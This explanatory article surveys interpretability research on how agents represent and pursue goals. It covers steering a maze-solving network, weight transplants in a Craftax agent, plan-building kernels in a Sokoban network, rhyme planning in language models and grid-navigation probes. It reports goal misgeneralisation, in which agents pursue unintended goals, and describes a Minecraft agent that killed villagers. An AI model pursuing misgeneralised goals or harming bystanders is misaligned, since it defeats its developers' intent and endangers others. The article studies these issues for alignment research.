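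The edits only partly controlled the mouse, for at least two reasons. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than the edits did, so information about the cheese probably also reaches later layers through parts of the network that Mini and colleagues had not found. The edits also had to overcome the mouse's other goal, which was to reach the top-right corner. It was hardest to steer the mouse to targets far from the route between the start and that corner. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually still went to the top right.

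Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. They are redundant because several channels carry the same information, and distributed because that information is spread across the network. A small edit to each of the 11 channels worked better than a much larger edit to one. The representations are retargetable because writing a new location into them changes where the mouse goes. The network is a little like a target robot that has at least 11 copies of its slot and also tends to head for one end of the corridor. To control the network fully, someone would have to find all the copies and counteract that tendency.

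A follow-up project, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, looked at the last convolutional layer, where many channels correspond to directions of movement. High activations in channel 121, for example, make the mouse go up. In mazes like those used in training, the way to the cheese was almost always up when this channel's activations were high. In other mazes, high activations still made the mouse go up about 95 per cent of the time, but going up usually led it away from the cheese.

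Setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 per cent. The edit may not have changed a goal, since the mouse rarely needs to go up to reach that corner and weakening any upward tendency should help. By this layer, "up" can serve either goal, so the layer is a poor place to change one goal without affecting the other.

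### Is the location of the cheese a goal?

When the maze results first appeared online, a reader asked why the researchers treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation rather than as its belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the mouse's belief, not its goal. On this view, editing the channel deceives the mouse about the cheese's location, and the mouse goes to the wrong place because it is still seeking cheese.

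Some other experiments by Mini and colleagues support the reader's interpretation. They made a steering vector by recording the network's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations in the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this "cheese vector" while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding it had no effect, although it should have made the mouse more eager if the vector represented a desire for cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In most of their examples, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. These results suggest that the vector mainly represents the presence of cheese at a particular place.

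They made a second vector by comparing a maze with an altered version in which an open path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, which would be closer to a goal. But the vector might only represent an open path there. Subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

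One of the researchers replied to the reader that by "motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse towards a place that depends on where the cheese is. Any motivation must ultimately be made of simpler parts that are not themselves motivations, and a cheese detector can be one of those parts.

We can call the number in the target robot's slot either a belief about the charger's position or a target. These two descriptions may lead to the same predictions if an agent only ever pursues one kind of object.

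When an agent can pursue more than one thing, changing where it looks for its target is different from changing which target it pursues. Suppose a robot can fetch either a box or a ball. It stores the location of each, and a separate number determines which one it fetches. If the robot is set to fetch the box and we change the box's stored location, it will still try to fetch the box but will look in the wrong place. If we change the separate number instead, the robot will have a different goal and will go to the ball's stored location to fetch the ball.

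Nobody has found anything like this third number in the maze network. The mouse's goal may depend on all the weights that turn the cheese's location into movement. The reader also doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent, because the effect of a false belief would depend on the agent's plans. The researcher agreed.

A wrong goal can be just as hard to tell from a false belief when nobody has edited the agent. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes an experiment with VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft. When a villager in brown stood still under some leaves, VPT attacked the villager as if chopping down a tree, and often killed it. The paper classes this as goal misgeneralisation, but also describes VPT as mistaking the villager for a tree. If so, VPT's goal of chopping wood may have been what its developers intended.

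### Transplanting weights

In *Searching for Goals*, Bush (2025) looked for a goal that could be switched in the Craftax agent, as a small-scale test of Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search. Craftax rewards the agent for a range of achievements, many of which depend on others. To make a pickaxe, for instance, it needs a crafting table, and for that it needs wood. Bush thought an agent with so many tasks might keep a representation of its current goal, which a researcher could overwrite. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and has about 5 million weights. It chooses actions using a record of its past observations.

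Bush trained probes on the agent's activations to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. Bush then used the directions found by the probes as steering vectors, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals. Bush concluded that the agent does not appear to represent its goals explicitly.

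The comparison between probes is weak evidence for this conclusion. A probe trained on the maze network's cheese channels might not outperform one trained on the picture of the maze either, since the cheese is visible in the picture, but those channels still affect what the mouse does. The failure of steering is better evidence, but it covers only the directions that these probes found, and the network may use others.

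Bush had more success with the agent's weights. The method has four steps:

1. Copy the trained agent and train the copy for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else. Penalise changes to the weights, so that training alters them as little as possible.
2. Rank the copy's weights by how much they changed.
3. Transplant the most-changed weights into the original agent, and leave all its other weights alone.
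4. Run the edited agent for 1,000 episodes and measure how much of the new reward it earns.

Bush retrained copies of an agent on 12 different rewards, including hunting zombies, making torches, gathering coal and placing stone on water. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights from a retrained copy into the original agent was enough to make the original do as well as the copy.

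When Bush repeated the training five times with the same reward but different game worlds, many of the same weights changed most each time, so the choice of weights was not arbitrary. Training the agent to hunt zombies also changed many of the same weights as training it to hunt skeletons, which takes similar skills. When Bush transplanted the weights for two goals at once, the agent usually pursued both.

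Bush interprets these results as evidence of goal-specific reflexes. On this account, separate sets of weights make the agent act in certain ways under certain conditions, such as mining coal when coal is nearby. Training it to gather coal strengthens the reflexes that help with coal. The agent seems to have no general slot that could hold any goal, so it is unclear how this method could give it a goal unlike those it already had. Ten of the 12 rewards were for things the agent had already learned to do in ordinary play, and the other two were for actions that help it explore.

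In this respect, the Craftax agent is more like the value robot than the target robot, because the value robot needs a different set of changes for each new destination.

Transplanting weights from a retrained copy of the agent shows which weights are enough to produce the new behaviour, but someone still has to retrain a copy for every new goal. The number of weights may be small partly because the penalty on changes pushes training towards small edits.

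Bush also does not directly test whether the agent relies on reflexes or on planning, and describes the results as inconclusive about what the transplanted weights do. For example, the agent needs a stone pickaxe to gather coal, and it might make one because it plans ahead or because it has a reflex to make pickaxes whenever it has the materials. Some game-playing networks appear to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban by editing the plans represented in its network.

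### Why a steering vector can fail

Even when a steering vector fails, another edit to the same activations may work. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) show this in *Policy Gradient Steering* with an agent in a small grid world where two routes lead to the same goal square. They trained the agent only to reach the square, and it took the upper route 43 per cent of the time. They then tried to make it prefer one route.

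A standard steering vector, the average activations on the upper route minus those on the lower route, barely changed the agent's choices. The network has no memory, so its activations depend only on what it currently observes. At the fork, an agent about to go up and an agent about to go down have the same observation and therefore identical activations. Their activations differ only once they are on different routes, so the vector captures only the results of the choice.

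Poupart and colleagues' alternative uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each activation would alter the probability of an action. In its simplest form, the steering vector is

*v* = average of (*G* − *b*) ∇ₕ log π(*a* | *o*)

Here π(*a* | *o*) is the probability the network gives to action *a* when it observes *o*, and ∇ₕ is the gradient with respect to the activations *h*. *G* is the reward that followed the action, scored by the new preference, and *b* is a baseline such as the average reward. Actions that led to the preferred route count positively, and those that led to the other route count negatively. At the fork, the gradients for "up" and "down" differ even though the activations are the same.

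| Method | Takes upper route when steered up | Takes lower route when steered down |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 57% |
| Difference in activations | 41% | 52% |
| Gradient-based vector | 82% | 83% |
| Retraining the weights | 86% | 92% |

This helps to explain why the cheese vector worked. Mini and colleagues compared activations from two pictures, one with cheese and one without. In a network with no memory, this comparison can only pick out what differs between the pictures, such as where the cheese is. A fixed preference for cheese would be the same in both and would cancel out. The method is therefore much better at finding what such a network represents about its surroundings than its goals. Bush's Craftax agent has a memory, so this limitation may not explain why steering failed there.

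Poupart and colleagues also tested their method on larger networks. In a chess network trained to imitate human players, they made a separate vector for each of three tactics, using 40 puzzles per tactic. All three vectors made the network more likely to find the right move, and they still worked when added together.

The results in simulated football were less consistent. One team went from 6 completed passes per match to about 30, although the number varied widely between matches. Another team's completed passes fell from 70 to 28 with a passing vector made from its own matches.

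A change in behaviour does not by itself show what a vector represents. In the grid world, the vector might only make the agent more likely to choose "up" at the fork. The agent would then reach the same square by a different route.

### Do old goals survive retraining?

Bush measured how well the edited Craftax agents pursued their new goals, but not whether they had given up the old ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that earlier goals can survive retraining. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had only one goal, and the other 96 had a second stage of training, where the goal could differ from the first. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276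 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had given them no reason to prefer one new object to another. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two objects' scores determined how likely the agent was to choose one over the other. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

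Agents trained in two stages still favoured features of their first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. If both goals were red, for example, the second stage strengthened the preference for red and the agent learned less about the new shape. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could produce quite different preferences.

Something similar may have happened to the maze network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* speculates that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then began learning to find the cheese, but training ended before the first goal disappeared.

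The features that an agent learns from its goal are also hard to predict. In Brown and Young's experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

Brown and Young predicted their agents' preferences well from training history alone, using a model with only a few variables for each agent. If the networks contain anything that corresponds to those variables, such as a number for how strongly an agent favours crosses, it would be a good place to try changing the agent's goal without changing its beliefs. Brown and Young studied only behaviour, so they did not look inside the networks for anything like this.

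## How does a represented goal become a sequence of actions?

An agent with a goal still has to work out what to do next. This is easy for the target robot in the corridor, because moving towards the charger always helps. Other goals require actions in a particular order, and an early mistake can make them impossible to achieve. An agent might achieve such goals by planning, or it might rely on a large collection of reflexes, as the Craftax agent may do.

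Researchers understand this process best in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They can follow a plan as it forms inside the network, and they have traced much of how the plan forms to particular weights. The evidence about language models is more limited and comes mainly from how they write rhymes.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled board until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

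The network follows a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its training is "model-free", meaning nobody gave it a model of the game or a component for predicting what a move will do. It learned from rewards alone: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 point for each box pushed onto a target, minus 1 for each box pushed off, and minus 0.1 for every step.

The network has three main layers, each with 32 channels. Each channel is a grid that matches the board, as in the maze network. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Its activations carry over from one tick to the next and from one move to the next. This gives it a memory, which the maze network lacks, so it can build up a plan gradually.

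The network's behaviour suggests that it plans. When researchers show it the opening board ten times before letting it move, its solve rate improves by 4.7 per cent. It also often pauses for a few steps before acting, even when nobody makes it wait. But a set of learned rules might also work better with more computation, so this evidence does not settle the question.

### Three conditions for planning

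*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* defines a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent does not need a separate model of its environment, as long as it predicts the consequences somehow.

To look for plans, Bush and colleagues first had to guess what form they might take. They supposed that the network labels every square of the board with two predictions:

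- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. Across the whole board, the labels trace the agent's path and the routes of the boxes.

They trained linear probes to predict both labels for each square from the 32 activations at the matching position in a layer. As a baseline, they also trained probes on the raw picture of the board, to check how well a probe could predict the labels without the network's activations. The probes on the activations did far better. In the Craftax agent, by contrast, probes on the raw observation had done just as well as those on the activations.

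Including the eight neighbouring squares greatly improved the baseline probes but hardly helped the others. This suggests that the network stores the prediction for each square at that square's own position.

Most of the evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from changes in the decoded labels. In one level, the first plan is to push a box down a short corridor, where it would block the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that works. Bush and colleagues designed these levels and selected the examples, so the examples show that the network revises plans but not how often it does so.

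They also ran a more systematic test on levels where a corridor has a box and a target at its far end and a second target at its entrance. The agent starts beside another box, which it can push straight onto the entrance target, but doing so seals the corridor and makes the level impossible to finish. A network that works backwards from the far end should need more time to discover this when the corridor is longer.

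The results fit this prediction. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. To do so, it needed two extra steps of computation when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

The network also responds to changes made partway through a level. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the decoded plan switched to a different route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives.

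Finally, Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans influence behaviour. They built two sets of 200 levels, where each level had a short way and a long way to finish. The two ways differed in the agent's path in one set and in a box's route in the other. Without intervention, the agent takes the short way.

They then used the vectors found by the probes to steer the agent. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

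| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success of the random vectors varied widely between sets, so the comparison is clearest for box routes in layer 3. The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, so the agent had to fill in most of the route itself. In the examples they show, the decoded plan changed along the whole route, which suggests that the edit altered the plan and not just the next move.

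### How the network builds a plan

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing where it comes from. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain much of where the plan comes from in another network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its channels and found that they could read the plan without probes. Many of the channels each represent one direction of movement, and a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move from that square in that direction. For example, a channel for pushing boxes right is active at the squares from which a box will move right.

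Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. There are 59 of them: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. The other 37 channels include some for the agent's next move, some for the positions of objects, and 21 that they could not interpret.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps. The network could still recompute those channels' activations from the current board and its other channels.

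| Stored information erased from | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last row shows that the number of channels does not explain the difference. The other channels contribute somewhat, but the network relies much more on what it stores in the path channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels over 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits based on probes. Editing the agent-movement channels worked only 53.2 per cent of the time, partly because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The corresponding edits based on probes worked 20.7 per cent of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute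 the weaker results of probe-based edits to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The network forms its plan using kernels, small grids of weights that update each square based on the squares around it. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board, so a short corridor is enough to show how they work. Suppose the corridor has a wall in cell 2, a box in cell 5 and a target in cell 8, and the agent can reach either side of the box. We need only two path channels, one for pushing the box left and one for pushing it right.

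1. Kernels that respond to objects create short starting segments. The box activates both channels at cell 5. The target activates the right channel at cell 7, because a push to the right from there puts the box on the target.
2. Other kernels, called plan extension kernels, copy activation into neighbouring cells. In the right channel, one segment grows forwards from the box and another grows backwards from the target until they meet in cell 6. In the left channel, the segment from the box grows into cells 4 and 3.
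3. Targets and walls add negative activation, which stops the segments. The target prevents the right-hand route from continuing into cell 8, and the wall stops the left-hand one at cell 2.
4. The extension kernels copy negative activation as well. It spreads from the wall into cells 3 and 4 and prunes the left-hand route.
5. The two channels inhibit each other at cell 5. By now, activation in the neighbouring cells supports a push to the right but not to the left, so "right" wins.

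The table shows the result of each stage. Arrows mark positive activations in the left or right channel, and crosses mark negative activations in the left channel.

| Stage | Cell 2 (wall) | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (box) | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting segments | × | | | ← → | | → | |
| Extension and stopping | × | ← | ← | ← → | → | → | |
| Pruning | × | × | × | ← → | → | → | |
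| Competition | × | × | × | → | → | → | |

The real network is more complicated than this, with several channels for each direction, activations that take many values, and stages that overlap. It also needs kernels for turning corners, which copy activation from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker than the kernels that extend a route in a straight line, so a route turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.

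Some channels hold moves that are about 10 to 50 steps away. These channels are not part of the competition between directions, so the network can store a plan to push one box down through a square while another box is about to move to the right through the same square. After the box moving right has passed, the later move transfers to a short-term channel.

Another set of kernels turns the boxes' routes into a path for the agent, which has to stand behind a box to push it. Further channels pick out the part of that path at the agent's current square, which gives the next action. After the agent moves, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan just carried out.

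Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by intervening in the network. In one level, they made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network kept the blocked route, planning a path straight through the wall. They repeated the edit across 512 levels, at places where the network had been about to prune a route. The edit preserved the route in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. The lower figure may reflect other sources of negative activation in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels that connect the two directions left both routes active.

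The same explanation accounts for the network's failure on much larger boards than it trained on. Its training boards were 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and on much larger ones its plans fade before they connect. Strengthening the kernels that maintain and extend the plans lets them reach further. In their main text, Taufeeque and colleagues report that multiplying these weights by 1.4 solves a 40 by 40 level, but their appendix gives 1.2 as the factor that works and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4. A modest increase helps, but too large an increase disrupts the pruning of bad routes.

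The same main structures appeared in four more networks that were trained separately. The account does not yet explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Where the goal enters the plan

A target square creates activation from which a route grows backwards, and it stops the route from going any further. Without a target, a segment could still grow from a box, but it would have nothing to connect to.

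Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to estimates of value. Targets supply positive activation and obstacles supply negative activation. Both spread along the possible routes, and the network picks the option with the strongest activation. The network resembles the value robot in the corridor, except that it draws up a new table for every board, based on where the targets are.

These values differ from the training reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so an accurate estimate of reward would be lower for longer routes. The path activations do not seem to record a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one tends to connect first.

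To separate the two explanations, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two partly built routes in the network's memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, but both were two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The agent's tendency to take the shortest route is mostly a side effect of how quickly its plans grow, though an observer who saw only ordinary play might conclude that the agent wants to take the shortest route.

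Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues use this term for a trained network that searches for options that score well on its own objective. The evidence for search is strong, since the network extends several routes, abandons some and selects one. It is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective. It represents where the targets are, but the tendency to push boxes onto them is encoded in the weights that make a target the end of a route.

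The Sokoban agent's goal is hard to swap. The targets move from level to level, but the agent always has to put boxes on them, so training did not require the network to store that goal in a form that could vary. A researcher might redirect a box by writing a target's activations onto an ordinary square, but the agent would still be trying to push boxes onto targets, with false information about where they are. The edits to the maze network's cheese channels were similar. The edits in the Sokoban studies change the agent's route or its next move, but not its goal.

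Making the agent keep boxes away from targets would probably require changing the kernels that respond to target squares. The extension kernels might not need to change, because they describe how boxes move regardless of their destination. This bears on the disagreement over Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search, because some of this network's planning machinery looks reusable for other goals, but the parts that start and stop a route depend on its current goal.

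### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model that has to end a line with a rhyme could wait until the last word to select one that fits, or it could select the last word in advance and write a line that leads up to it. Both methods can produce the same line.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates which method is used by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku using 30 million units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They traced which features contributed to a word to form a hypothesis about how Haiku produced it, then tested the hypothesis by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

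Researchers gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline, the token between the two lines, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and strengthened one for "green", the last word of the second line changed only if they made the edit at the newline.

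The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

Some of the edited lines no longer rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for instance, Haiku built a sensible second line ending in the injected word "green", even though the couplet needed a rhyme. The planned word therefore seems to be separate from whatever makes Haiku rhyme. Haiku may not recheck its planned word against the rhyme, or the edit may have been strong enough to override any check.

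Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned the other poems, or the features the researchers identified may not have captured the planned words. Across all topics, their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each explanation applies to only one prompt, whereas the Sokoban kernels work the same way on every board.

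### How common is planning in language models?

Later studies looked for similar planning in models with public weights. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning. They argue that being able to decode a future word is not enough, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has a predictable continuation but needs no plan.

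Choosing between "a" and "an" is a simple test of whether a model plans its next word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only if it is going to follow it with a word like "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right.

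In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching such features off made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct, and strengthening them corrected many mistakes. These effects mostly disappeared when the researchers stopped the planned word's features from acting through other features, so the planned word influenced the choice of "an" mostly indirectly. The edits made little difference when the right answer was "a", perhaps because the models choose this more common article by default.

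Writing a whole line of verse requires a longer plan, and the same models showed less planning here. Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, whereas without edits they produced the intended rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. But the models did not adapt the rest of the new line to the new rhyme. With the edit in place, a model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme at the end of the line it had written without the edit as at the end of the line it had written with it.

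The Qwen models usually seem to retrieve the rhyme near the end of the second line. Features that detect the approaching line break direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the model copies the rhyming sound from there. Some features in the larger models represent a particular last word slightly earlier, such as "night" before the model writes "in the night", which looks like planning over a few words.

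In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, calling implicit planning universal. They made steering vectors from the difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, and added them at a single token. Without steering, one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

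To test whether the words in the middle of a line prepare for the rhyme, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model that had written them to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models chose a word with that rhyme at similar rates.

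These results may be compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's. A phrase such as "in a golden" makes "light" a likely ending even if the model chose the rhyme only a few words earlier. This would count as preparation in Maar and colleagues' test, but it would not show that the model had planned the whole line.

In most of the 23 models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. Steering there may change how the model represents that word's sound. If a model treats "pain" as rhyming with "sick", it will produce a rhyme for "sick" whether or not it plans ahead. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

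*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares what probes can decode at the newline with what models use there, in three model families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from activations at the newline than from those at the first word of the next line. The researchers then replaced the newline activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of lines in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes could decode the rhyme from their newline activations. These two models kept using the last word of the first line instead.

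In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from that word to the newline around layer 30. Five attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, do most of this transfer. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads copied from the last word to the newline, 57 per cent of lines took the other rhyme, nearly as many as when they replaced all the newline's activations in the layer where that worked best.

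Smaller models show little sign of a plan at the newline. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing their newline activations at every layer with those from a poem with a different rhyme produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Injecting a feature for a rhyming word at the newline usually made that word the first of the next line, not the last. Jacopin lacked the tools to find features the way Lindsey and colleagues did, so the injection test may have missed features that represent planned words, but the replacement test does not depend on finding features. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on how far the Haiku finding extends, not as a refutation of it.

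Models may also plan on one task and not on another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and Watts (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poem where Haiku had planned. When it wrote code, it switched between the two, sometimes from one token to the next. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen describe planning in the Qwen models as a set of separate mechanisms, not one general ability.

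Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the way language models learn may explain this. In ordinary training on text, the model always sees the correct earlier words, so it is penalised little for failing to prepare for a later word. Reinforcement learning exposes a model to the consequences of its own earlier choices and may favour planning more strongly. The Sokoban network learned this way, as do many current language-model agents. Those agents are also far more capable than Haiku and the other models in these studies, so we cannot tell from these results how much today's best models plan.

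### What carries over from the puzzle

The Sokoban network and Haiku both represent something about the future before they act, and editing that representation changes the steps in between. Both also work backwards from an end point. The network extends a route back from a target, and Haiku's planned word shapes the phrase that leads up to it. Causal tests support this in both cases.

There is evidence that the Sokoban network evaluates its plans, but the rhyme studies provide no closely comparable evidence for language models. The Sokoban network builds routes, drops the ones that hit walls and chooses between the rest. Haiku had two candidate words active at the same time, but the experiments do not show whether it compared the lines they would lead to. A model could meet the two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for language models without making such a comparison, by choosing a suitable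 word and writing towards it.

Plans were also easier to locate in Sokoban than they are in text. Every square of the board has a matching position in every channel, so researchers knew where a plan for that square was likely to be. A line of verse has no such fixed map. The results for Haiku and Gemma-3-27B point to the newline, but the Qwen and Llama models that Ma and Rui patched rely on a different token for the same task. It is even harder to guess where a model might store a plan for fixing a bug or running an experiment.

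The plans also differ in length. In Ma and Rui's poems, the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, while the Sokoban network stores moves up to about 50 steps ahead. A language-model agent may produce thousands of tokens during a task, but it can write its plan down and reread it, so it has less need to keep a long plan in its activations. A researcher who finds no such plan there cannot conclude that the agent has none. Arghal and colleagues have tried to decode plans from a language model that moves around a grid, a task closer to Sokoban than writing a poem is.

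## What do language-model agents encode about their goal and surroundings?

The Sokoban network receives its board as an image. Arghal and colleagues gave a language model a similar problem in text as part of Project Telos, which Mario Giulianelli of University College London leads within the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a mentoring scheme. *Introducing Project Telos*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, describes a series of increasingly strict tests of an agent's behaviour, each meant to rule out another explanation for its success, such as memorisation. The team also uses probes to find out whether the agent's network encodes information relevant to reaching the goal.

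### The agent and its grids

The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. At each step, its prompt contains an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and a square grid with one symbol per cell: # for a wall, an underscore for an open space, A for the agent and G for the goal. The model writes some reasoning, then names one move: up, down, left or right. The next prompt shows the updated grid but not the earlier moves, which the agent doesn't need to remember.

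The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from empty rooms to mazes with no loops. Arghal and colleagues generated 300 of them and ran the agent ten times on each. Because the whole grid is visible, they could calculate the best moves from every cell and mark each of the agent's moves as optimal or not.

The study's early trials hid the cells that the agent had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B then retraced its steps and headed into dead ends it had already seen, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time. The main experiments kept GPT-OSS-20B on its low reasoning setting because it otherwise did not finish reasoning about the harder grids. Its scores don't show what current agents can do, but the study is useful for its method and for what it shows about how this one model works.

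The model's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. They were always optimal in empty rooms but only 66.6 per cent of the time in full mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, swapping its rows with its columns or exchanging the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. These changes keep a grid equally difficult, but they would have revealed a bias like that of the maze-solving mouse, which tended to head for the top-right corner wherever the cheese was.

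Arghal and colleagues then added a key to some grids. When a locked door blocked the route to the goal, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. A third type of grid had two equally short paths to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without a key.

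The 75 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, since a random wrong move would often bring the agent closer to the key too. The preference for the path with the key is clearer. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt may also be responsible, since it explains how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Running the same grids with a prompt that describes K as a decoration would help separate the two explanations.

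### Decoding a map cell by cell

To find out what the model encodes about the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the last three tokens before it starts to reason. These tokens only mark the end of the prompt and the start of the model's turn, so any information about the grid in their activations must have come from earlier tokens.

A probe then takes the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and labels that cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or, for positions beyond the edge of a smaller grid, padding. Repeating this for every cell with the same activations produces a complete map. Arghal and colleagues tried a linear probe and a nonlinear one, a small network with 1,024 hidden units. The table gives the results from their conference poster.

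| Grid | Cells correct, nonlinear probe | Cells correct, linear probe | Agent's exact cell found | Goal's exact cell found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 83% | 80% |
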